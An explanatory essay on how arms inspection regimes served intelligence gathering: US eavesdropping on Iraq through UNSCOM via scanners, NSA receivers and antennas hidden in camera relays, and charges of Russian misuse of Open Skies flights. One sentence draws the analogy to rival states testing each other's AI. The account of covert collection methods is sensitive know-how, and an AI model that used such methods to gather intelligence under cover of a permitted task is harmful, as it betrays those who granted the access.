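# Inspection regimes used for intelligence gathering: UNSCOM in Iraq, the Open Skies Treaty, and what they imply for rival states testing each other's AI

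## What inspections are for and what else they can reveal

An arms inspection is a visit, overflight or measurement that outsiders use to check what weapons a state has and whether it is keeping a promise about them. Inspectors need to enter or observe places that governments normally close to foreigners, and what they learn there can serve other purposes. Two inspection regimes of the 1990s were accused of being used this way. UNSCOM, the United Nations Special Commission, searched Iraq for forbidden weapons from 1991 to 1998, and US intelligence agencies used its access to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Under the Treaty on Open Skies, states in Europe and North America photographed one another's territory from the air, and American officials later accused Russia of using its flights to choose targets.

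### Why states let inspectors in

Arming is expensive, and much of the spending gains a state nothing if its rival spends just as much in reply. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put military spending in 2016 at about 2.2 per cent of world output and ask why rivals so seldom agree to spend less. They argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, cannot be the whole answer, because inspection can remove that fear. A state can prove it is keeping an agreement by opening its territory to inspectors. If the other side sees enough, it will catch cheating early and respond before the new weapons make a difference, so neither government has to trust the other. The inspected state accepts this openness in exchange for something it wants, usually the rival's restraint.

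Inspections can also prevent trouble. *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, lists deterrence and early warning among the benefits. A government may decide that the consequences of discovery would be too serious, and early warning leaves time to settle a doubtful case by diplomacy.

Domestic politics can also matter. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that leadership changes and unrest create openings for agreements, and that at such moments governments that had expected a rival to deceive them will take a calculated risk on a deal with intensive verification. The Open Skies talks seem to fit this argument. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recorded in *Intelligence and Security Implications of the Treaty on Open Skies* (1993) that in November 1991, a month before it dissolved, the Soviet Union dropped its objection to opening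 all of its territory.

### Checking compliance, and what comes with it

Verification means checking whether a state is keeping an agreement, by any mix of inspection, sensors and declarations. In Iraq, for example, UN inspectors compared the list of weapons the government had handed over with what they found on the ground. Verifiers gather data, carry out technical analysis and then judge whether the state has complied, and UNIDIR notes that this judgement is often partly political. A panel of government experts that reported to the United Nations (2007) counted Security Council decisions, as well as treaties, as a source of the obligations being verified, and UNSCOM's work rested on such a decision.

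Some agreements need no inspectors because unilateral monitoring is enough. This means watching another state without its cooperation, for example by satellite, by spies or by interception. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit their battleships without providing for inspections. Coe and Vaynman explain that a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers would report any cheating early enough. Unilateral monitoring fails when activities are smaller or better hidden. Iraq hid the extent of its nuclear programme from the United States before the 1991 Gulf War, and the US failure to detect it was a large part of the case for putting inspectors inside the country.

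Signals intelligence is one branch of unilateral monitoring. The US National Security Agency's *Signals Intelligence (SIGINT) Overview* defines it as intelligence from the electronic signals and systems of foreign targets, including their communications, radars and weapons. For example, a listening post might record radio calls between an air-defence battery and its headquarters. Distance limits what such a post can pick up, so an eavesdropping agency would find an inspection team attractive if the team had radios, cameras and freedom of movement inside the country.

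Collateral information is anything an inspector learns besides whether the inspected party is complying. Coe and Vaynman give the example of inspectors who visit a military base to confirm that it holds no forbidden weapons, and who may also learn how to attack it or what other forces the state has. They treat this as the main obstacle to arms control in general, because access wide enough to prove compliance may also expose the inspected state to attack or defeat.

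### The terms imposed on Iraq

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove it out early the next year. The UN Security Council set the terms of the formal ceasefire on 3 April in *Resolution 687* (1991). Iraq had to give up all chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. It had fifteen days to declare what it held and where. UNSCOM would then inspect the chemical, biological and missile sites, including any that Iraq had not declared, while the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected the nuclear sites with UNSCOM's help. Long-term monitoring would follow, to detect any attempt to restart the weapons programmes.

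In return, Resolution 687 promised to end the ban on Iraqi exports, mostly oil, which had been part of a near-total embargo since August 1990. The Council first had to approve a scheme to compensate victims of the invasion and agree that Iraq had completed every disarmament step. Any of its five permanent members could therefore use its veto to keep the ban in place. The arms embargo was to stay until the Council decided otherwise.

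Charles Duelfer, an American who served as UNSCOM's deputy chairman, explained the logic of this bargain in *The Inevitable Failure of Inspections in Iraq*, written before the 2003 invasion. Iraq bore the burden of proof. It had to account for its weapons, and the inspectors had only to verify that the account was complete. The bargain assumed that Iraq would value oil sales and normal commerce more than its weapons, an assumption Duelfer judged "dead wrong". Later evidence complicates that judgement. Coe and Vaynman, citing the post-invasion investigation, report that Iraq had no such weapons by the time of the invasion and had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Hidden stockpiles therefore cannot explain all of Iraq's resistance to the inspectors.

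UNSCOM had unusually broad legal access in Iraq. According to the United Nations' account of the commission, Iraq agreed in an exchange of letters in May 1991 that inspectors could travel without notice, enter any site, copy records, interview people, take aerial photographs and install monitoring equipment. They could also communicate by radio and satellite without restriction.

The commission's own resources were modest by comparison. It cost about $25 million to $30 million a year to run, and governments supplied aircraft, equipment and experts worth roughly twice what it spent in cash. By the end of 1999, more than a thousand people from over 40 countries had served on its teams.

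### Open Skies and inspection by mutual consent

In 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union open their skies to each other. Moscow refused because it regarded overflights as espionage and thought the Americans had more to gain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021). President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, when both countries already had satellites, and widened it to the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact.

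The main purpose of the *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) is openness, so that a government can see for itself that a neighbour is not massing troops. The treaty does not limit any weapon, so its flights are not verification in the strict sense, though its preamble mentions monitoring compliance with other arms control agreements as one possible use. States without satellites gained most from the flights, and the chief US negotiator told the Senate committee that the United States did not expect to be the main beneficiary. By October 2019 the parties had flown about 1,500 missions, under detailed rules on aircraft, cameras and routes.

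Under the Open Skies Treaty, each party may fly over another as many times as the other may fly over it. The United States had to accept up to 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus, which count as one party. Every government that negotiated over the cameras knew that the same cameras would fly over its own bases, so it had a reason to limit their capabilities.

Iraq had no comparable protection. It could not inspect anyone in return, and it had no lawful way out. A party to Open Skies can leave on six months' notice, whereas Iraq's refusal to cooperate was a breach of the ceasefire terms. When Iraq stopped all UNSCOM activity on 31 October 1998, the Security Council unanimously condemned the decision, according to the United Nations' *UNSCOM* chronology. UN principles of 1988, which UNIDIR reprints, say that states or an organisation carry out verification with the "explicit consent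 of the parties". Iraq did formally accept Resolution 687, three days after the vote, but as a defeated state under embargo. An Open Skies member that suspected spying could therefore bargain, retaliate in kind or withdraw, while Iraq could complain to the Council or obstruct the inspectors. Obstruction looked the same whether Iraq was hiding weapons or protecting other secrets.

### Three ways an inspection can serve intelligence

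Under the same UN principles, states should request inspections only to determine compliance and should take care "to avoid abuses". The forms of abuse differ in who collects the information and who knows about it.

By-product intelligence is information that someone picks up incidentally during an authorised inspection and that a member state then keeps for its own use. Suppose an engineer on loan from a defence ministry inspects a missile plant for the UN, goes home, and tells colleagues how the plant's air defences were laid out. The inspection permitted everything the engineer saw. UNSCOM relied on governments for experts and equipment, which made this kind of collection possible throughout its existence. Duelfer mentions that the United States flew U-2 surveillance aircraft over Iraq on the UN's behalf, and a government that operates the camera could easily keep the pictures.

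Covert piggybacking is secret intelligence collection that uses an inspection body as cover without its knowledge. The main example is US eavesdropping on Iraq through UNSCOM, which came to light in 1999. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, add that the CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup against Saddam Hussein.

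Which of these descriptions fits can depend on what the inspectors' own leaders knew. If UNSCOM had approved a listening device to find hidden weapons, and a government also kept the recordings for itself, that would be by-product intelligence. A second device that the same government installed without telling UNSCOM would be piggybacking. The Iraqi government would have had difficulty telling the two apart.

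Lawful reuse occurs when a party uses information that an agreement allows it to collect for a purpose the agreement did not intend. An example is the American complaint about Russian flights under Open Skies. The Heritage Foundation (2020), a conservative think tank, quoted a senior US official who said in November 2019 that Russia was "misusing the treaty in their targeting of critical U.S. infrastructure". The official gave no details, and Heritage could only suggest that the remark may have referred to Russian flights in 2017 around Washington and beyond. The quotation shows that Washington made the charge, but it is weak evidence that the charge was true.

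Collecting data on Open Skies flights is lawful, but some uses of that data may not be. Article IX of the treaty requires parties to use it "exclusively for the attainment of the purposes of this Treaty". *Closing the Open Skies* (Kertysova, 2021) describes a looser rule, under which the flights can serve any other purpose as well as observing forces and infrastructure. Picking targets is hard to reconcile with Article IX, but the treaty's purposes are broad, and outsiders cannot readily see how another country's analysts use the photographs.

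The Senate committee made a related distinction in 1993 between illicit collection during a flight and the loss of secrets through observation that the treaty permits. All the negotiators agreed to ban signals intelligence from the flights, and a host country can search an aircraft for a forbidden receiver. A search does not protect against a permitted camera, so the host has to move equipment indoors or stop sensitive activity until the aircraft has gone.

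### Timeline

The Iraq dates come mainly from the United Nations' *UNSCOM* chronology. The Open Skies dates come from the Congressional Research Service, Kertysova and the Government of Canada's *Treaty on Open Skies, Helsinki, 24 March 1992*, a record that Canada keeps as one of the treaty's two depositaries.

| Date | UNSCOM and Iraq | Open Skies |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | | Eisenhower proposes mutual overflights; the Soviet Union refuses |
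| May 1989 | | President Bush revives the proposal |
| 3 April 1991 | The Security Council adopts Resolution 687 | |
| 6 April 1991 | Iraq accepts the resolution | |
| 18 April 1991 | Iraq makes its first weapons declaration | |
| 24 March 1992 | | States sign the treaty in Helsinki |
| 31 October 1998 | Iraq halts all UNSCOM activity | |
| December 1998 | The United States and Britain bomb Iraq for four days | |
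| 17 December 1999 | The Council replaces UNSCOM with a new inspectorate, UNMOVIC | |
| 1 January 2002 | | The treaty enters into force |
| 22 November 2020 | | The United States leaves |
| 18 June 2021 | | Russia gives notice that it will leave on 18 December |

A state that let a rival test its AI systems would face the same problem, because the access a tester needs to find out whether a system is dangerous can also reveal what else the system can do and how to attack it.

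## How US agencies listened to Iraq through the UN inspectors

UNSCOM had no intelligence service, and its first chairman did not expect to need one. Rolf Ekeus, a Swedish diplomat who ran the commission until the summer of 1997, thought Iraq would quickly give up its weapons so it could sell oil again. In the Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (2000), he recalled this hope lasting a month or two. At a chemical weapons plant, the first inspectors found the remains of documents Iraqi staff had burned just before they arrived. At another site, guards opened fire when inspectors chased a convoy of trucks leaving by the back. UNSCOM now had to look for things Iraq had not declared, and it asked governments with spy planes and trained analysts to help.

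### Borrowed staff, aircraft and analysis

In September 1991 UNSCOM hired Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer, to help set up an office in New York that would sort and assess information from governments. Ritter later led many of the commission's most confrontational inspections. He resigned in August 1998, complaining that Washington and the Security Council no longer supported them. Two months later, before the press revealed the eavesdropping, he described in the Yale-UN Oral History's *Scott Ritter* (1998) how the commission obtained its intelligence.

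Governments lent the commission much of its staff. Ritter explained in Frontline's *what UNSCOM Achieved* that people who read spy-plane photographs for a living work for governments, mostly in intelligence, so UNSCOM had to recruit them from there. Charles Duelfer, the deputy chairman, said in the Yale-UN Oral History's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000) that he was on secondment from the US State Department. Ritter left the UN payroll in 1994, and when he returned in July 1995 the US Department of Defense paid his salary. Both men owed their loyalty to the UN chairman but were still employed by the US government.

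The U-2 flights show how much of the work Americans did. UNSCOM drew up a list of sites to photograph and gave it to the State Department, which passed it to the Pentagon. US Air Force crews flew the missions from Taif in Saudi Arabia. Ekeus stressed that the American pilot was formally under UN command, which mattered because Iraq might otherwise have hanged a captured pilot as a spy. The film still went first to Washington, where American specialists processed and studied it. UNSCOM initially received only prints and written reports, although it later obtained the rolls of film.

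Satellite images came with tighter conditions. American officials showed them to UNSCOM staff, at first only to the Americans among them, and then took them back. Ritter said that he and his colleagues threatened to stop using the images unless everyone who needed them could see them, and that Russian and French planners eventually did.

Inspection teams assembled and trained in Bahrain, where the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia ran an office called Gateway. It briefed inspectors before missions and helped debrief them afterwards. The debriefings went to the four governments, whose analysts sent their conclusions back to UNSCOM. When inspectors seized large quantities of Iraqi documents, UNSCOM sent bundles to the United States, Britain, France and Russia for translation, and kept only the most sensitive papers for its trusted translators in New York.

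Israel also had useful information, but US rules barred Washington from passing on another country's intelligence unless American sources could confirm it, so Israeli reports meant for the UN piled up in Washington. Ekeus let Ritter approach the Israelis directly in October 1994, and from July 1995 Ritter took U-2 film to Israel, with American permission, for Israeli analysts to examine. The journalist Barton Gellman pointed out in Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999) that Israel gained access to American photographs in return.

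David Kay, who had led early nuclear inspections, told the same programme that relying on intelligence agencies was "a bargain with the devil". He thought the inspectors could not have found anything without the agencies' help. But he expected that the longer the relationship lasted, the more the agencies would use their access for their own missions, often for legitimate reasons.

### Reporting to the chairman and reporting home

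Ekeus tried to keep governments from treating UN inspectors as their own. In one of the first contested inspections, in 1991, American team leaders reported their findings directly to Washington. According to Gellman (1999), in the Washington Post article *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N*, Ekeus said he objected strongly and stopped the practice. UNSCOM's experts signed a contract promising to report only to the chairman and to take no instructions from their governments. A government that wanted information had to ask Ekeus, who might release an inspection report after removing sensitive details, such as the names of foreign companies that had supplied Iraq.

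Ritter said that the contracts did not stop governments from debriefing their inspectors. A missile expert who worked for the US government could hardly refuse to tell it anything, so Ekeus authorised some reporting in advance to keep it within the rules. According to Ritter, Russian embassy officials in Baghdad questioned Russian inspectors during missions and then briefed the Iraqi deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz. Ekeus thought that most of his staff had kept their word, though neither he nor Ritter could know what every inspector said at home. In January 1999 a senior US official confirmed to reporters that Washington had debriefed Americans after they served on UN teams, but said that they had not reported separately while serving.

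Some of the intelligence that reached governments had nothing to do with forbidden weapons. It was a by-product of the inspections and required no listening device. To find out whether the Special Republican Guard, an elite force that protected Saddam Hussein, was also hiding weapons material, Ritter had to learn its normal duties first. He read its logbooks and, with the chairman's authorisation, discussed what he found with experts in Israel, the United States and Britain. Iraq complained to the Security Council that inspectors had studied maps of troop movements, military codes, telecommunications networks and the files of security officers. Ritter told the Yale-UN Oral History that he had done everything on the list and more, because Iraq had scattered the evidence across such places. He also agreed that the information would have been valuable to the governments that received it.

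After the bombing of December 1998, Ritter alleged that the US military had used his team's work to choose targets. He said bombs had hit the sleeping quarters of a commander and of Saddam's bodyguards at a barracks in Tikrit that nobody outside Iraq had known about until his inspectors found it. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who succeeded Ekeus, told Frontline that he strongly doubted the allegation because the Pentagon had many other sources and would not rely on just one for something so serious. Ritter based his claim on a briefing photograph and his belief that no other source existed, so it is plausible but unproven.

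### Why the search led to Saddam's bodyguard

Iraq used its most trusted forces, the ones that guarded the president, to hide weapons material. Ritter described small cells under Saddam's secretary, Abed Hamid Mahmoud. Each cell hid one programme and did not know the others existed. It could call on the Special Republican Guard for trucks and soldiers, who were not told what they were moving. Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam who had commanded the Special Security Organization, defected in August 1995 and confirmed that the leadership had ordered the concealment.

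The concealment staff and the bodyguard also used the same encrypted radio frequencies, so a receiver that picked up orders to move documents would also pick up messages about the president's protection. Thomas Lippman and Gellman reported this in The Washington Post on 8 January 1999. *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, a message from Klevnas to an anti-sanctions mailing list, reproduces their article. Ekeus told the two reporters that he had briefed members of the Security Council on the problem in early 1997, including the possibility that a search for weapons might help someone track Saddam.

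UNSCOM tried to expose the concealment by provoking it, in an operation called Shake the Tree. An inspection team would arrive unannounced while a U-2 overhead photographed any vehicles that left. Inspectors on the ground noted licence plates and when Iraqi officials picked up a radio or telephone. They could then work out who had called whom and what had moved as a result. Ritter said that teams sometimes went to places where they expected to find nothing, to get a normal reaction for comparison.

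Radio interception could add the content of the calls to this record. The table lists the three channels the Post described, though some details of each are disputed.

| | Portable scanners | NSA monitors | Antennas in camera relays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1996–97 | From March 1998 | From 1996; out of use before December 1998 |
| Who approved it | Ekeus | The US government, with Butler's knowledge | The US government, reportedly without telling Ekeus or Butler |
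| Equipment | Commercial scanners and digital recorders | Automated receivers in fixed positions | Antennas inside the UN's own relay stations |
| Path of the data | Couriers carried recordings abroad | Satellite relay in a nearby country, then the NSA in Maryland | Unclear; possibly radio bursts to passing aircraft |
| Who decoded it | Israel, Britain and the United States | The NSA | Unclear |
| Who saw the results | The decoding governments; UNSCOM in part | US agencies; Butler and Duelfer in part | US agencies |
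| What it yielded | Iraq's methods of concealment | More of the same, and material about Saddam's security | Ordinary army communications |

### Scanners in the inspectors' luggage

The Post reported that the scanners were Ritter's idea, and that on a trip to Israel in 1995 he asked Israeli intelligence for commercial scanners that covered all frequencies and for recorders that inspectors could carry. Frontline reported that the CIA provided the listening devices, and Ritter relied on a team of CIA officers to help run the inspections in which his staff used them. Both governments may have supplied equipment at different times.

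Inspectors had to carry the scanners into Iraq because the target was low-powered VHF radio, which is hard to pick up from far away. They first mapped the frequencies the Iraqi security forces used, then recorded the traffic of the Special Security Organization, the Special Republican Guard and other bodies close to the president.

Ekeus approved these "special collection missions" in 1996. He later justified them in the Yale-UN Oral History by saying that Iraq was listening to everything the inspectors said, so he decided to listen back, and that the Security Council's terms allowed UNSCOM to use sensors. Most of the sensors he described sampled air or water or measured radiation at suspected weapons sites. Recording the president's bodyguards with a radio scanner was a much wider use of the same permission. Ekeus seems to have recognised the danger, because he insisted on a multinational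 operation and said that the lead country was not the United States.

UNSCOM could not decode what it recorded, so couriers took the recordings to Israel, Britain and the United States. The messages included warnings that inspectors were on their way and orders to hide material. UNSCOM learned from them how Iraq organised its concealment, but the translations came back too late for inspectors to reach a hiding place while the material was still there. The officials who described these messages assumed that Iraq was protecting weapons. Investigators later found that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, so some of the orders may have concerned papers and leftover equipment.

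Ekeus, the chairman, soon lost control of even this approved channel. *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role* (Gellman, 1999) quotes a memo he handed to John Deutch, the director of the CIA, in September 1996. Ekeus wrote that UNSCOM had carried out three special collection missions since January and "has been denied access to the data". The inspectors had risked carrying the equipment, yet their chairman had to ask an American agency for the results. According to the Post, Israel's decoding service, Unit 8200, supplied complete transcripts. That is hard to reconcile with the memo unless the Israeli transcripts came later or Ekeus was complaining about recordings that had gone to the United States.

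### The NSA takes over

In March 1998 the United States replaced the portable scanners with automated receivers that stayed in place when inspectors left. American officials said the change was for safety, because Ekeus and Butler had feared that Iraq would harm inspectors caught with the scanners. Ritter said that Washington had pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw so that it alone would control the intelligence. Both explanations may be correct, since the unattended receivers spared inspectors a real danger but also meant that they no longer collected the data.

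The new receivers monitored only the frequencies that interested the NSA. They sent the traffic through a satellite relay in a nearby country to NSA headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, for decoding and translation. The NSA returned "tear line" transcripts, with the more sensitive material removed. Some UNSCOM officials suspected that the NSA also worked slowly on purpose, to avoid revealing how well it could read Iraqi codes.

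Washington allowed only Butler and Duelfer to see the results, excluding Ritter, who had designed the operation. The Post attributed his exclusion to his marriage to a Russian and a US investigation into whether he had improperly given classified information to Israel. Ritter replied that both Butler and the US government had approved his work in Israel.

American officials said they passed on everything relevant to forbidden weapons. They kept the rest, including material that might help to destabilise Saddam's government, although they said it had proved of little use for that. UNSCOM could not check either statement. At one point its officials were so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit the NSA at Fort Meade and look at the raw material. The visit may have reassured them about the material they saw, but the NSA still chose what to collect and what to send.

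*A Most Unusual Collection Agency* (Vest and Madsen, 1999), an article in The Village Voice, reports that an Australian specialist who worked on the system in Baghdad had similar doubts. Ritter told the Voice that Washington wanted foreigners with US security clearances to operate the equipment, and that Britain withdrew its people after the Americans refused to explain how they would use the data. UNSCOM then borrowed the Australian, who arrived in July 1998. Within weeks he told Ritter that the volume of data was very high, that nobody was telling him whether any of it was useful, and that the operation did not look like UNSCOM's work. Ritter is the only public source for this account, and press reports in early 1999 disagreed about which US agency had installed what. But the account fits the Post's description of a system that the NSA directed for its own needs as well as the UN's.

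Butler's statements about this channel are difficult to reconcile. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that he told a news conference in January 1999 that UNSCOM had never spied for anybody or helped others to spy. He told Gellman he had always insisted that any assistance relate strictly to disarmament. Butler could have sincerely believed this if he regarded the intercepts as a tool for finding weapons. But UN officials said he had told advisers to the Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, that he knew of no eavesdropping under cover of inspections. That denial was false if the Post was right that he was one of two people at UNSCOM who received the transcripts.

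On the same day, US officials publicly acknowledged only that Washington had received intelligence as a by-product of the inspections. They denied that it had worked with UNSCOM in order to undermine the Iraqi government. That denial was about the purpose of the collection, so it left open how Washington used the results.

### Antennas inside the camera relays

The third channel used UNSCOM's system for watching factories and laboratories after inspectors had left them. The ceasefire terms had provided for this long-term monitoring, and the Security Council imposed it in Resolution 715. UNSCOM began installing video cameras in May 1993, and the system grew to cover more than 300 sites. For the first three years the cameras recorded onto tapes, which inspectors drove out from Baghdad to collect.

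In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began to send the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations, so inspectors could see what was happening at a distant plant almost immediately. The United States had offered to build the relays. According to Gellman, who relied on unnamed US government employees and on documents about the classified operation, the American technicians who installed and maintained them were intelligence operatives. He reported that they hid antennas in the stations and placed some of the stations near important junctions of the Iraqi army's communications network.

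The United States wanted equipment on the ground because the Iraqi army used microwave links. A microwave link sends a narrow beam from one tower to the next, typically between hilltops. Aircraft and satellites have difficulty intercepting these beams because they are usually outside them. A receiver close to the path has a much better chance, but someone has to install and maintain it. The UN camera system gave American technicians a reason to build radio stations across Iraq and to keep visiting them.

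The antennas picked up large amounts of ordinary military communications between commanders and their infantry and armoured units, which were useful to American war planners but almost irrelevant to UNSCOM. One inspector told Gellman that the commission had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps. The scanners had collected information about Saddam's security because his bodyguards and the concealment staff shared a network, but no similar overlap could explain the collection of army communications.

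UNSCOM's staff noticed that something was wrong but didn't discover what. The system's main designer, an American military intelligence operative, made repeated "maintenance" trips between September 1995 and June 1996 and told the commission very little about them. He clashed several times with UNSCOM's director of operations, James Moore, a US Air Force colonel, and Washington eventually recalled him. At least two other technicians on the camera project came from the CIA's clandestine service.

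Gellman did not establish how the intercepts left Iraq. UNSCOM's technical staff detected short, unexplained radio bursts from the ground while American U-2s flew overhead. If those bursts carried the recordings, the aircraft that photographed Iraq for the UN may also have been collecting intercepted army communications.

### Why US officials took the risk

The United States already had access to Iraqi radio traffic through the scanners when it built the second system. A US official told Gellman that Washington wanted "independence of access" to Iraqi military communications and did not want to depend on a multinational body that might change how it operated. For that reason Washington decided not to tell Ekeus or, later, Butler about the system. Sources in Washington said the CIA did tell Duelfer, so that UNSCOM's headquarters would not interfere. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls.

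Officials said they had considered the chance that discovery would discredit international arms inspections. They went ahead because the conflict with Iraq was so important and discovery seemed so unlikely. In hindsight, they seem to have underestimated the risk of discovery. An Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted transmissions and told Tehran that Americans might be intercepting signals from the UN's headquarters there. Britain intercepted the agent's message. In May 1997, little more than a year after the relays began working, the British signals intelligence agency asked the NSA for an explanation. The NSA did not give one, according to Gellman's sources.

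The officials also weighed a benefit to the United States against harm that would fall largely on others. Butler's associates told Gellman he had said privately that, if the story was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers". He had spent his career on arms control and thought such piggybacking helped only the opponents of arms control.

### How strong the evidence for the antennas is

Ekeus did not believe the story when Gellman first put it to him. He argued that the relay stations stood in the open and that Iraqi counter-intelligence constantly took them apart, so its technicians would have found any added components. Ekeus knew the equipment and the Iraqi security services, so his objection is serious, but it is not decisive. A relay station contains antennas and electronics anyway, and a skilled designer would try to make the extra parts look normal.

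His later comments were less firm. In April 1999 he told Frontline that the operation was wrong and showed "a fatal lack of judgment" by whoever had ordered it, so he seemed by then to accept that it had happened. A year later, when an interviewer asked whether the Americans had used secret devices for other purposes, he said he did not know whether an undercover operation had taken place. If it had, he said, it was "stupid beyond belief", because it gave Russia and others a reason to attack UNSCOM. He added that the people responsible had been amateurish and had not got what they wanted, but Gellman's sources had described a large and valuable flow of intelligence.

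Ritter offered partial support. He told Frontline that he had once come across activity in Iraq that looked like American intelligence collection without Ekeus's approval. When he raised his suspicions with Duelfer, Duelfer said he could not discuss the matter and warned that further digging could bring trouble with the FBI. Ritter then gave Duelfer a page-and-a-half memo but did not tell Ekeus, explaining that he was "American, above all else". He refused to say whether the activity involved the camera relays and admitted he might have been mistaken. His story is better evidence about divided loyalties inside UNSCOM than about the antennas.

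In January 1999 a senior US official flatly denied placing agents on UN teams. When Gellman asked again before publishing his March article, none of the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon or the CIA would repeat that denial. The White House then said that everything the United States had done was to help UNSCOM break through Iraq's concealment, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*. It refused to comment on whether it had kept UNSCOM uninformed.

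Susan Wright, a scholar of biological disarmament who wrote the article "The Hijacking of UNSCOM", said in a statement from the Institute for Public Accuracy that journalists had confirmed Iraq's suspicions of American espionage. The evidence is strongest for the scanners and the NSA monitors, because US officials acknowledged the interception and described it in detail. The evidence for the hidden antennas comes mainly from Gellman's unnamed sources and the documents they described. Their account is probably true in outline, because it gives specific dates, people and equipment, and the refusals to deny it add some weight.

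### The coup attempt of June 1996

A more serious allegation is that the CIA used an inspection to support a coup attempt against Saddam. In June 1996, a US-backed coup plot that depended on units of the Special Republican Guard collapsed. That month, the inspection team UNSCOM 150 was in Iraq, confronting the Special Republican Guard at its own sites. Ritter said that nine members of the team came from the CIA's covert action branch, whose paramilitary specialists were good at working in hostile territory and also knew how to plot coups.

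In a book due out in 1999, Ritter suggested that the team might have helped organise the attempt. CBS News, citing The New York Times, noted that he did not offer proof of all his claims, and he told Frontline that he had "no direct evidence". He relied on the timing, the choice of sites, the CIA officers' background and an Iraqi's remark that the United States was using his team to support a coup.

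The Iraqis were well placed to know, because they had infiltrated the plot months earlier and captured a satellite communications device that the CIA had given to the conspirators. Vest and Madsen, drawing on a book by Andrew and Patrick Cockburn, wrote that Iraqi agents used the device to tell the CIA's team in Jordan that they had arrested everyone. But Iraq had good reason to tell an inspector that his mission was a cover for a coup, whether or not it was true.

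UNSCOM had its own reason to inspect Special Republican Guard sites, since it believed the Guard was moving forbidden material. The nine officers also had ordinary jobs on the team, including communications and logistics. The coincidence of date and place is therefore less striking, though some of the officers may still have had a second task. The White House said that no intelligence gathered in support of UNSCOM had been used in efforts to change the Iraqi government. The statement did not address whether CIA officers on the team had met the plotters or used the inspection to help them.

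Ritter accused the CIA of more in 2005 than he had in 1999. In 1999 he called the CIA officers he had worked with highly professional and said they did UNSCOM's work, adding only that he could not exclude the possibility that they were also doing something else. In 2005 he published *Iraq Confidential*, which Democracy Now!'s *Scott Ritter on the Untold Story of the Intelligence Conspiracy* (2005) introduced as an account of how the CIA had manipulated and sabotaged the UN's work to serve American foreign policy.

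## The 1999 disclosures and the inspectorate that replaced UNSCOM

The public learned about the eavesdropping in stages between October 1998 and March 1999, and the official American account changed as more came out. Over the same months, UNSCOM left Iraq for good and the Security Council began designing an inspectorate that would be harder for governments to use for spying.

### The partial account of October 1998

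On 12 October 1998 The Washington Post described Shake the Tree, an operation in which surprise inspections provoked Iraq into moving hidden material, and reported that new intelligence techniques let Washington look and listen as this happened. Gellman disclosed the following January that the Post had left out operational details at the US government's request. Readers in October therefore learned that American intelligence was helping the inspectors, but not clearly what part the inspectors themselves played in collecting intelligence.

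At the time, critics were accusing Washington of doing too little for UNSCOM. *UNSCOM, the US, and Iraq's Proscribed Weapons* (Mylroie, 1998), a newsletter that favoured a harder line on Iraq, took the Post's reporting that week as proof that the Clinton administration had held the inspectors back. According to the Post, officials had asked Butler in January 1998 to withdraw Ritter from Baghdad and cancel a search of the Special Security Organization's headquarters. After a policy review that spring, they slowed the most controversial inspections so that a blocked search would not commit the United States to war.

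### The reports of 6 January and the official replies

The United States and Britain bombed Iraq from 16 to 19 December in Operation Desert Fox. The weekend after the bombing stopped, Kofi Annan called Butler to his New York residence and asked whether the reports of eavesdropping were true. Butler denied them.

On 6 January the Post reported that Annan, according to his confidants, had convincing evidence that Washington had used UNSCOM to get inside the organisation protecting Saddam. One adviser said the UN could not be party to overthrowing one of its own member states. Some advisers admitted to Gellman that Annan was spreading his concerns to press Butler to resign in favour of someone Iraq might accept. That motive helps to explain the timing, though it does not make the charge false. Later that day Annan's spokesman said the Secretary-General had "no evidence of any kind" that UNSCOM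 had assisted US intelligence. A source close to Annan's staff told Lippman and Goshko that both Annan and the Clinton administration were fudging because neither could say openly what was happening.

The Boston Globe published its own account the same morning. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) reported that the operation had begun in February 1996 and was probably still running. US officials acknowledged the operation to Lynch privately, while the White House said publicly only that UN resolutions required member states to cooperate with UNSCOM. Ritter told Lynch that whenever his team found information about Saddam's personal safety, "we would dump it". This precaution could not have worked, because the foreign agencies that decoded the recordings could keep whatever the inspectors threw away.

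US officials first conceded only that they had received intelligence as a by-product of the inspections. A day later they confirmed the radio interception in detail. Lippman and Gellman (1999) noted in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that officials were now disclosing many details they had asked the Washington Post to withhold on national security grounds. Until then officials had denied using any intelligence connected with UNSCOM for American purposes, but they now admitted that Washington had kept some of it for itself.

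One senior official called this extra material "a kind of windfall", because the people hiding the weapons also belonged to Saddam's inner circle. That explanation fits the portable scanners of 1996 better than the receivers of 1998. By 1998 Ekeus had warned members of the Security Council about the overlap, and the National Security Agency was choosing which frequencies to record, so Washington knew what else it would hear when it took over.

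Other officials defended the collection more bluntly. A White House aide told Time that "the whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq", and an intelligence official asked whether his colleagues were supposed to put their fingers in their ears. The aide's remark undercut the official defence, which depended on distinguishing the search for forbidden weapons from general spying on the Iraqi government.

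### The antennas and the end of the windfall defence

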